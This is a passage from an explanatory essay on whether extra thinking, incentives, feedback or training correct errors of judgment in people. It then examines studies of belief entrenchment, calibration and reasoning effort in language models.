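| Percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | 8% |
| Counts with a diagram | 369 | 560 | 25% | 33% |
| Numbers and colours | 175 | 227 | 19% | 14% |
| Drinkers in a bar | 106 | 135 | 59% | 62% |

Across all the tasks, the very high bonus made students spend 39% longer on each question than the standard bonus did. Only the improvement on bat-and-ball puzzles was statistically significant. Anchors had about the same effect with either bonus. Raising the anchor by 10 raised students' estimates by about 4.9 with the standard bonus and 5.1 with the very high one.

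The sample was large enough to rule out gains of more than about 4 percentage points on the two abstract tasks, but a gain of up to 18 points remains possible on the version with counts and a diagram. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 economists and economics students to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by a quarter between no bonus and the standard one, and by another quarter between the standard bonus and the very high one.

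The experiment doesn't show what people could achieve with unlimited time. The students had up to 100 minutes for the whole session and nobody used all of it, so even those who could win a month's income chose to stop early. Students who spent longer on a question did slightly better, by about one percentage point per extra minute, but this is a correlation, and few people thought long enough to show whether the improvement would continue.

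### Ninety seconds of thought about a stranger

Thinking can also make a judgment more extreme. In 1973 the psychologist Abraham Tesser and a colleague gave people a likeable or a dislikeable partner, then either let them think about the partner or distracted them. People who had time to think felt more warmly towards the likeable partner and more coldly towards the dislikeable one than people who were distracted. In some later experiments, such as those in Valenti and Tesser's *On the mechanism of thought-induced attitude change* (1981), people had only 90 seconds to think.

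According to Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), Tesser explains the effect by proposing that thinking leads people to make their beliefs about someone more consistent with each other. Suppose you like a new colleague who seems warm, honest, clever and stubborn. After thinking about them more, you may decide that they are "determined" rather than "stubborn", which gives you four reasons to like them instead of three. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, add that the effect may depend on how people regard their own thoughts as well as how many they have.

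The effect seems stronger when people know less. Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and number of cognitions as determinants of attitude change*, described fictitious people to 64 participants using either four or eight adjectives. Thinking made attitudes clearly more extreme with four adjectives but not with eight.

Attitudes aren't correct or incorrect, so these experiments can't show directly that thinking took people further from the truth. But liking someone usually involves beliefs about them, such as that they are kind. If 90 seconds of thought predictably strengthens those beliefs, the change violates the martingale property. Someone who had read Tesser's papers could predict the direction of the change, and would have good reason to distrust it.

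The kind of thinking matters too. In *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification*, Min (2005) found that simply thinking about a topic made people's attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing the reasons for their attitudes made those attitudes slightly less extreme. In a study by Lord and Rebollar (2022), some participants described the personalities of people who support or oppose legal abortion, while others only listed synonyms for personality traits. The first group ended up feeling warmer towards people who agreed with them and colder towards people who didn't.

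### Second thoughts about headlines

Psychologists disagree about whether thinking harder makes people more accurate about politics or just better at defending their side. People who are good with numbers are more divided along party lines over climate change and gun control, which suggests they use their skill to defend their views. But people who do well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem are also better at telling true headlines from false ones, including headlines that suit their politics.

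Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, varied how much people could think instead of relying on such correlations. They asked 1,012 people online whether 16 headlines from social media were accurate. Half the headlines were false, and the true and false headlines were each split evenly between those favouring Republicans and those favouring Democrats. One group answered each question twice. The first time, they had seven seconds and had to remember a pattern of dots while they read. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked.

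After thinking, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones as before. The results imply that thinking reduced the odds of believing a false headline by about a third. For example, if 30% of people believed one at first, about 23% would still believe it afterwards. The improvement was similar whether or not the headlines suited people's politics.

This is good evidence that thinking can correct mistakes without new information, though seven seconds was only the average time people needed to read a headline. Some of the first answers may have been wrong because people hadn't finished reading or were busy remembering dots. The experiment therefore compared very little thinking with a normal amount, whereas the Nairobi experiment compared a normal amount with somewhat more.

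The extra time also did not change people's political bias. They were more willing to believe headlines that suited their own party, and this preference was just as strong after they had time to think. First impressions also had a lasting effect. When headlines went against their politics, people who gave a rushed answer and then reconsidered were worse at telling true from false than people who answered only once, without time pressure.

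Later work by the same researchers is less encouraging. In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, they note that analytic thinking tends to make new information fit better with existing beliefs, which doesn't always make people more accurate. A 2023 study by Bago and others suggested that more elaborate reasoning strengthens people's tendency to process information in ways that suit their beliefs. SIPS's *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), a psychology conference talk, set out plans to repeat that study with less risk of sampling bias.

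### Knowing enough to notice a mistake

Thinking helped most when people could find their mistake just by checking their first answer against something they already knew. Someone who says the ball costs 10 shillings can add up the prices and get 120 instead of 110. Someone who believes an absurd headline can remember facts that make it unlikely.

A student who doesn't know how to combine the percentages has no such check on the scan question, because an answer of 80% doesn't contradict anything in it. To see that 80% is wrong, the student has to think of imagining a group of, say, 1,000 women and counting the positive scans. Ten of the women have cancer, and 8 of those get a positive scan. About 95 of the 990 healthy women also get one, so only 8 of the about 103 positive scans come from women with cancer. Each step is simple arithmetic, but a student who never thinks of counting women could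 reread the percentages for an hour without finding the mistake.

Sometimes people have the right skill but don't realize a problem calls for it. The two card tasks have the same logical structure, and the same students did both. With the standard bonus, they solved 19% of the problems about numbers and colours and 59% of those about drinkers in a bar. A familiar story made far more difference than multiplying the bonus by 100.

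People often don't realize they need to look for another approach. Students rated their confidence in their answers to the card tasks at an average of 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7. Enke and colleagues conclude that such problems require "the right way of looking at the problem" more than effort.

More time and larger rewards are less effective at correcting political bias, because a partisan who checks a headline carefully still checks it against the same biased beliefs.

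### Seeing bias in other people

People could try to allow for their own biases if they knew about them, but they see bias much more readily in others than in themselves. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reported surveys in which people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective after reading a description of how bias could have affected those ratings.

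Intelligence doesn't seem to help people notice their own biases. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who did better on tests of cognitive ability and reflective thinking had, if anything, larger blind spots. *The New Yorker* reported this as showing that clever people are more biased, but *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in the paper, most biases were less common among people with higher ability. Clever people's main error is to overestimate how much less biased they are than others. People with smaller blind spots weren't generally less biased either.

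Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) found in *Bias Blind Spot* that the size of people's blind spot was unrelated to how well they make decisions, and that people with larger blind spots were less receptive to training meant to reduce bias. According to Carnegie Mellon University, only one of the 661 adults in the research said they were more biased than the average person.

More introspection may not reveal a bias. Someone who favours one side usually remembers thinking about the evidence and finding that side more convincing, and an unbiased person would remember much the same thing.

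### Listing reasons against one's own answer

A correction rule can give people a specific step to follow, even if they don't believe they are biased. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested one such rule on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right.

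In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions normally and another ten after writing down every reason they could find for and against each answer. In the second experiment, separate groups chose an answer and then wrote down only one or two reasons. Nobody learned whether their answers were right.

The table shows overconfidence (average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers) and calibration error, the same measure used for the weather forecasters.

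| What people wrote | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| One reason for their answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One reason against their answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One reason of each kind | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.006 |

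Listing all the reasons improved calibration about as much as training with feedback had in an earlier study. Extra effort alone can't explain the improvement, because writing down a reason in favour also took effort but had almost no effect. Koriat and colleagues think people already look for reasons in favour without being asked. *Known Unknowns* (2015) suggests that the same habit may have made observers too sure before the Iraq war that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction.

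Koriat and colleagues emphasize that calibration improved significantly when people wrote one reason against their answer, but not when they wrote one reason for it and one against. Yet calibration error fell by 0.006 in both groups, so the experiment is poor evidence that one instruction works better than the other. People found it hard to argue against themselves. The researchers had to exclude 11 of the 66 people in the "against" group because they wrote only or mostly reasons in favour.

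People who had listed every reason they could think of still didn't weigh them evenly. Their confidence in an answer rose with the total strength of the reasons for it (a correlation of 0.56) but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons they had written against it (0.00). Listing reasons seems to have made them more cautious in general without making them use the contrary reasons to decide which answers to doubt.

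### "Be unbiased" or "consider the opposite"

In a new version of the 1979 experiment with studies of capital punishment, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984, *Considering the opposite*) compared this kind of instruction with a simple appeal to be fair. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible. Others had to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

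Telling people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be unbiased did. The same was true in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The bias blind spot may explain the difference. People who think they are already fair don't know what to change when told to be fair, but they can still imagine a study with a different result.

Research on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one would have predicted it, supports the same conclusion. Koriat and colleagues report that neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about the bias reduced it, but that asking them how they would have explained a different outcome reduced it greatly.

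Considering the opposite also weakens the effect of anchors, which a reward worth a month's income did not. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler et al., 2000) found that experts relied less on an anchor after listing arguments against it.

The method doesn't always work. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2010) studied lawyers who predicted whether they would achieve their goals in a case. Asking some of them for reasons they might fail didn't improve their calibration. The lawyers were predicting future events, whereas Koriat's participants were judging what they already knew. The lawyers may also have considered the other side's case well before they were asked.

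Considering the opposite also requires knowing what the other side would say. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) developed a way to measure this by testing how accurately 200 people on opposite sides of three issues could present their opponents' arguments. Someone who can produce only a weak version of the other side's case may become more confident in their own view.

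The rule also tends to lower confidence, which helps people who are too confident, as most of Koriat's participants were. Someone who was too doubtful would need the opposite advice, and would first have to know that they were too doubtful.

Even with unlimited time, people would have a limited number of reasons to apply the rule to. Koriat's participants had about three minutes per question and came up with an average of 3.17 reasons. With more time they might have remembered a few more, but someone who had never heard of the Sabines would still have had to guess.

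## People who are told how often they were wrong

The people who listed reasons for and against their answers never learned which answers were right. Feedback might correct mistakes that thinking does not. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) tested this in *Mental Models and Learning* by giving students the same problem 200 times and showing them the outcome each time. Students who had all the information needed to solve the problem ended up further from the right answer than students who had to learn from the outcomes alone.

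### The same problem 200 times

Out of 100 projects, 15 are successes and 85 are failures. A computer picks one at random and runs a test that gives the right result 80% of the time, for successes and failures alike. If the test is positive, how likely is the project to be a success?

The most common answer is 80%, which is just the accuracy of the test. It ignores the base rate, meaning the share of successes among all the projects, so psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. Bayes' rule gives

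$$\frac{0.15\times 0.80}{0.15\times 0.80+0.85\times 0.20}=\frac{0.12}{0.29}\approx 0.41$$

As with the breast cancer scans, most positive tests are false alarms. After a negative test, the chance of success is 4%.

Sixty-four students received all these figures. Only 5% gave the right answers at first, and 56% ignored the base rate completely. Another 64 did the same task without knowing how many projects were successes or how accurate the test was, so at first they could only guess. After every round, both groups saw the test result and whether the project was a success, and a list of all earlier results stayed on the screen.

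| Average estimate after a positive test (correct answer: 41%) | Round 1 | Round 100 | Round 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the figures | 64% | 53% | 54% |
| Students without the figures | 60% | 47% | 46% |

The difference came from the students who knew the figures and began by ignoring the base rate. The others who knew the figures ended up about as accurate as the students who didn't know them. Of all the students who knew the figures, 13% gave the same wrong answers in round 200 as in round 1.

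They had plenty of evidence against those answers. In 200 rounds, about 58 projects test positive, and about 24 of those succeed. That record is roughly a billion times more likely if the true chance of success after a positive test is 41% than if it is 80%.

### Why the feedback didn't sink in

Esponda and colleagues suspected that students who thought they had solved the problem saw little reason to study the results. They ran further versions of the experiment to find out:

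- In one version, the computer told students after the first round if their answers were wrong, without giving the right ones. By round 200, their average estimate after a positive test had fallen to 43%.
- In another, students could lock in their answers at any point and stop seeing results, though they couldn't leave early. Only half of those with the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds, against 94% of those without.
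- In a third, a table on the screen kept count of the results and showed what share of positive tests had been successes. The average estimate fell to 44% for students with the figures and 41% for students without them.

A simple model separates the effect of confidence from that of inattention. A student's first estimate *p<sub>0</sub>* counts for as much as *η* observations. The student then takes in only a fraction *σ* of the *n* observations that follow, in which the actual rate of success is *f*. The new estimate is

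$$\frac{\eta\,p_0+\sigma n f}{\eta+\sigma n}$$

Esponda and colleagues estimated *η* at 4.2 and *σ* at 0.10 for students with the figures. With these values, the formula lowers the students' average estimate from 64% to 51% after 58 positive tests, close to the 54% they reached. If they had taken in every test, the average would have fallen to 43%, because their confidence was worth only about four observations. For students without the figures, the estimates of *η* and *σ* were 2.2 and 0.18, which means they were less sure at first and paid more attention. Esponda and colleagues conclude that confidence and inattention contributed about equally to the gap between the groups.

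A second experiment produced the same pattern with a different mistake. Each player and a computer voted for either a safe 6 dollars or a gamble that paid 10 dollars or nothing. The gamble went ahead only if both voted for it, and the computer voted for it only when it was going to pay 10. Voting for the gamble therefore never paid less than 6 dollars, but many people saw it as a choice between safety and risk and voted for the safe 6 dollars. By the last of 99 rounds, 57% of people who knew the payoffs and the computer's rule voted for the gamble, compared with 75% of those who had to work out from results what each vote paid.

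When the researchers made the description more complicated, people were less confident in their first answers. By the last round, 70% of those with full information voted for the gamble. The confusing description helped people learn by making them less sure they already understood the problem.

### Learning to report lower numbers

Calibration training can make people's stated confidence more accurate by showing them their overall record so that they can recalibrate. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, thought such training might be misplaced. The coherent weather forecaster couldn't plan to recalibrate this way, but most people aren't coherent forecasters.

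In the classic experiment, *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people assessed 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A three-session version worked the same way. The benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Koriat and colleagues took the speed of the improvement as a sign that people had simply learned to adjust the numbers they reported.

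A follow-up, *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?* (1980), supports this reading. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the trained people between three months and a year later, and compared them with 12 untrained people and eight experts on calibration, including themselves. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people.

| | Untrained | Trained | Calibration experts |
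|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus percentage correct | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had about half the calibration error of the untrained group. They also claimed certainty less often, and when they did, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 85% for the untrained group.

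The last row of the table shows sensitivity, which is how much people's confidence rose from hard questions to easy ones, divided by how much their accuracy rose. Perfect sensitivity would be 1. Accuracy was about 24 points higher on the easy questions, so someone with a sensitivity of 0.30 would be only about 7 points more confident on them. Training did not help people tell which of their answers to trust. It may also have looked more successful than it was, because the test happened to be about as hard as the ones they had trained on.

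The experts knew that people tend to be overconfident, and all eight were underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think they had overcorrected.

### Weather forecasters and political forecasters

Weather forecasters get far more practice than anyone in these experiments. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed results from routine forecasts and experiments, and found that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for both rain and temperature.

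Weather forecasters' good calibration doesn't prove that feedback caused it, since they also have good data and scientific training. But experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors are well calibrated too, and like the forecasters they soon find out whether they were right.

The Good Judgment Project tested whether training helped with harder questions. It was one of five university-based teams in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training on base rates, averaging different estimates, revising forecasts and common biases (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*).

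The table gives average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, so they are twice what they would be on the scale used earlier for the weather forecasters. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.5.

| Tournament year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These are useful gains for an hour's work, although the comparison leaves out people who attempted 30 questions or fewer, and training may have affected who kept going. The questions changed every year, so forecasters couldn't have improved by memorizing answers. But all the questions were about politics and economics, so the tournaments didn't test whether trained people made better judgments about anything else.

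Experience helped much less than training. All the forecasters could see their scores and how they ranked within their group, but a previous year in the tournament did not significantly improve their accuracy. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans both scored 0.39. People who revised their forecasts more often were usually more accurate, and *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that time spent deliberating also predicted accuracy. Both results are correlations, and keen forecasters probably put more effort into every part of the task.

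Starting from a comparison class, a group of similar cases whose base rate is known, was the technique associated with the most accurate forecasts. Chang and colleagues give the example of the US intelligence assessments that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of the world's countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as did about 17% of those in the Middle East. These figures couldn't settle the question, but they were a reason for caution, and Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered them.

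### A manager who never sees the people she rejected

Some experience misleads because it shows only part of the results. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth examined people who select candidates and then see only how the ones they chose perform. They showed that these people can have a high success rate, and therefore great confidence, with little or no skill.

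Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 70 of the applicants would do well without help. The manager favours smooth talkers, who are slightly worse at this work, so only 12 of the people she hires would do well without help. Choosing at random would have given her 14 on average. The company then trains its new staff, and half of those who would otherwise have failed do well.

| | Would do well without help | Rescued by training | Do well if hired |
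|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hired | 12 | 4 | 16 (80%) |
| 80 rejected | 58 | 11 | 69 (86%) |

The manager sees that 80% of her choices worked out and concludes that she is a good judge of people. She would have done better by choosing at random, but she can't learn this from experience because she never sees the second row. Another 20 years of hiring would only make her more confident. As with Nora, who kept handing over too few tasks, her own decisions determine the evidence she learns from.

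She could find out by hiring some applicants at random, but the difference is only about six percentage points, so she would need about 500 hires of each kind to be reasonably sure of it. A company is unlikely to pay for such an experiment if its manager already seems to be right 80% of the time.

Hogarth later called environments "kind" if their feedback is prompt, accurate and complete, and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. One of his examples is a doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue before making a prediction and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

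Daniel Kahneman, known for studying biases, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly, expected to disagree about expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance, as in poker. Experienced firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts usually don't, however confident they feel.

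By these standards, the experiment with the 100 projects was a very kind environment. The probabilities never changed, and feedback came at once and didn't depend on the students' answers. Many students still didn't learn, so a kind environment is not enough if people think they already know the answer.

People can also pick up a new bias from accurate feedback. Suppose trainee doctors learn that fever with a rash means a common disease, and fever with a cough means a rare one. If a patient has a rash and a cough but no fever, they tend to diagnose the rare disease, even though the common one has a higher base rate. A popular explanation is that correcting trainees' mistakes about the rare disease draws their attention to its distinctive symptom. *Errorless Irrationality* (2026) instead proposes a single account of this bias for people who learn with or without feedback.

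### A narrow habit or a general rule?

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) compares calibration to physical fitness, which people can build through habit, feedback and repetition. A sceptic could reply that feedback teaches only a narrow habit, such as lowering one's confidence by ten points, rather than a general way to find and correct errors.

The best evidence for the sceptic comes from Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, which tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts did two tasks before and after the course. In one, they judged whether statements comparing the populations of two cities were true. In the other, they gave ranges meant to contain a city's population 90% of the time.

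Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges but underconfident about the statements. The course made them less confident about both, which greatly improved their ranges but worsened their underconfidence about the statements. Analysts who improved more on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

The published averages imply that after the course, the analysts were still overconfident about the ranges by at least 12 points and underconfident about the statements by about as much. These errors nearly cancelled out, so overconfidence averaged over both tasks fell from 21 points to 1. Kelly and Mandel think the course, which mostly warned against overconfidence, made people less confident without making them better at judging when they were right.

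Feedback can also help less when the subject changes. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, asked petroleum engineering students for ranges that should have contained the answer 80% of the time. Feedback raised the share that did from 42% to 59% on general knowledge. On petroleum engineering, the share was only 50%, about the same as for students who had received no feedback.

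Other results suggest that some students in the experiment with the 100 projects learned that the base rate matters, and not just that 80% was too high. At the end, both groups saw clear summaries of the results and then received a new problem with all its figures, in which 95% of projects were successes and the test was 85% accurate. Of the students who had worked with figures from the start, 25% ignored the base rate completely, compared with 47% of those who had never had any figures before. But the students who had worked with figures still gave the base rate too little weight on average. Their average answer after a negative test was 41%, when the right answer was 77%.

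The sceptic is largely right that training people only by telling them how overconfident they have been does not carry over to new tasks, because the size and even the direction of that error vary from task to task. Teaching people to look for a base rate seems to carry over better, since it gives them a method they can use on a new problem. Such teaching probably explains part of the Good Judgment Project's success with new questions every year.

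A more general correction rule would be to keep a separate record for each kind of question and adjust confidence by that record. The analysts could easily have done this for ranges and statements. Separating easy questions from hard ones would be more difficult, because people have to sort each question before they know the answer. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff point out that, to the person answering, the easy questions are mostly the ones they already feel sure about.

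## Language models that reason for longer

With a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, researchers can come close to holding a reasoner's knowledge constant while giving it more time to think, which they can't do with a person. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. These act as its prior and stay fixed while it writes out its reasoning before answering. If the model has no search tool and receives no new data, any systematic change between its first answer and its last must come from thinking.

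### A slope that should be zero

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the martingale property into a test of such reasoning. Over many questions, a coherent reasoner's starting probabilities should reveal nothing about the changes that follow. The test fits a straight line:

$$\Delta b=\beta_0+M\,b+\text{error}$$

Here *b* is the starting probability, *Δb* is the change after reasoning, and the slope *M* is the score. If *M* is positive, high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall.

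Suppose a model starts at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 on three questions and ends at 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. The changes are −0.03, 0 and 0.03. Their slope against the starting values is 0.06/0.60, or 0.1, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

The study covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The models forecast events, judged opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and predicted from reviews whether a conference would accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It did so with no special instruction, an instruction to consider that it might be wrong, or an instruction to argue only for its existing belief.

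In step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the value-laden Reddit questions. These figures are for a single step, and the effect can build up. If each of ten steps increased a probability's distance from one half by 3.7%, a model that started at 0.60 would end at 0.64. At 10.3% per step, it would end at 0.77.

Across all the tasks, telling models to think critically barely helped, with an average slope of 0.072 against 0.075 for no instruction. The difference was larger in step-by-step forecasting, where the published slopes average 0.018 with the critical instruction, 0.031 with none and 0.062 with the one-sided instruction. But all three negative slopes in step-by-step reasoning came from models told to argue one side about a paper, which is odd if the score measures stubbornness.

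Debate had mixed effects. None of the 18 slopes for forecasts under debate differed significantly from zero. For papers, however, GPT-4o with no special instruction had a slope of 0.19 in debate, compared with 0.07 in step-by-step reasoning.

Slopes further from zero were associated with worse forecasts. On the fitted line for step-by-step forecasting, a slope of zero corresponds to a Brier score just under 0.25, which is the score for always saying 50%, and a slope of 0.04 corresponds to a score worse than 0.25.

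### Stubborn or too hesitant?

He and colleagues call the pattern "belief entrenchment", but a positive slope can also come from a model that starts out too hesitant and rightly becomes more confident. Suppose a model first gives a set of events an 80% chance each, and 90% of them happen. Moving to 83% then reduces its expected squared error from 0.100 to 0.095. If only 70% of them happen, the same move produces the same slope but increases the error from 0.220 to 0.227.

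A coherent reasoner would have neither problem, so the slope does show a fault, but not whether it lies in the first answer or in the reasoning that followed. He and colleagues found a small overall tendency for reasoning to move beliefs towards the truth. Entrenchment was linked to poor forecasts, which suggests that some of it was harmful, but a correlation across experimental conditions can't show how much of it was.

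The probabilities also came from GPT-4o rather than the models themselves. GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning as "an independent third-party observer" and gave its own probability after every step. The score therefore partly measures how much the argument would sway a reader. Two human raters mostly agreed with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but this shows only that people read the arguments much as GPT-4o did.

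Random errors by the judge would have hidden entrenchment, because they push the slope down. If the judge's first reading is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, simulated a perfectly coherent reasoner and added such errors to its probabilities. Its slope was −0.035 instead of zero. A systematic error, such as the judge growing more confident whenever it reads more argument, could still produce a positive slope.

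He and colleagues also did not systematically study models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Most leading models are now trained this way. DeepSeek R1, which had this training, showed significantly less entrenchment than the other models in the study.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Tasks with known answers avoid the problem of interpreting a slope. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks of this kind on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. In one, the model read that it had an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and had to say how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer.

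Other questions imitated famous puzzles. One mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer was one, but models often recognized the birthday paradox and began solving that instead.

In the clearest example of longer reasoning weakening a good prior, Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours correlated most strongly with grades (0.73), and without extended reasoning the model relied mainly on them. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well.

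When the researchers added examples of 8 or 16 other students with their real grades, the model kept relying on study hours however long it reasoned. The examples prevented the mistake that longer reasoning had made worse without them. All the models made smaller errors when given these examples.

Gema and colleagues set out to find failures, so their tasks don't show how common the problem is. Qwen3-32B predicted grades better with more reasoning, while several other models showed no clear trend. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high.

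### What coin flips can correct

New evidence can move a model away from a biased prior even when the model writes no reasoning. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured the probabilities that small models gave to the next flip of a coin. Every model started out favouring heads. Telling the basic versions how biased the coin was had little effect, and they generally still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Showing them actual flips worked much better. Three flips helped considerably, though even 100 did not bring the models fully to the right probability.

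One reason may be that the models forgot. Their predictions resembled Bayes' rule with a discount, in which every new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a factor *γ*. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. The total weight of all the flips can never exceed

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is about 11 flips for the model with the longest memory. A reasoner like this would keep changing its estimate after every run of heads, however many flips it had seen. But Gupta and colleagues estimated the discounts with a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through, and forgetting old flips is sensible if the coin can change.

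*BayesBench* (2026) compared models' estimates with those of Laplace's rule over 100 coin flips. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, and larger ones often became far too sure of heads or tails.

Akke and colleagues found a similar overreaction in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose chemistry and biology experiments and received the results in batches. After the researchers corrected for errors in measuring beliefs, the slopes were negative, meaning that the models' beliefs moved too far in response to new data. This was especially true after the first batch.

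He and colleagues found the opposite, but their models responded only to their own arguments. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so they don't show that newer models are less stubborn when they reason alone.

The models in the chemistry study also collected poor evidence. Their reasoning mentioned exploring 92% of the time, yet the experiments they chose were mostly close to ones already in the prompt. As with Nora and her teammate, their own choices limited what they could learn. Explicitly instructing them to explore made no difference. Removing the past results from the prompt, while keeping a statistical tool that had learned from them, made the models' choices more varied.

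### More effort from newer models

Many services now let users choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) ran GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high effort in a game tournament. The model had the same parameters at both settings, but at high effort it considered more possible moves and won more often. The rules of a game determine what follows from each move, so a player can discover a good move just by thinking.

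Longer reasoning helped less on reading questions. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5's accuracy on questions about office documents stayed between 59.1% and 59.8% at four depths of reasoning, although the deepest used about twice as much computation as the shallowest. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that the accuracy of numerical estimates depended more on the choice of model than on reasoning effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that, across eight models, higher effort often raised overall success but failed on some tasks that lower effort solved.

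More reasoning improved GPT-5.5's forecasts in *FutureSim* (2026). The largest gain came from using some reasoning instead of none, and the benefit levelled off at high effort. The model could search for information, so some of the gain may have come from finding more evidence.

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tested the value of evidence more directly by giving models research tools. All 12 models improved. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 44% to 58%, and its Brier score fell from 0.698 to 0.564. Prediction markets still did better, at 65% and 0.498.

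There is also evidence that reasoning can reduce confirmation bias. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise conclusions when they receive conflicting information, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. Turning on extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. This result comes from only one model, but it is evidence against the assumption that longer reasoning always entrenches beliefs.

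*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models. Training models to think at length made them correct themselves, test hypotheses and admit uncertainty more often, but well-calibrated confidence was more closely associated with correct answers than these habits were.

### Asking the same model again

A model with more time could also solve a problem repeatedly and take a vote among its answers. This works if its mistakes are scattered, but not if it keeps making the same one. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express the difference as a margin:

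$$\Delta=p-\kappa(1-p)$$

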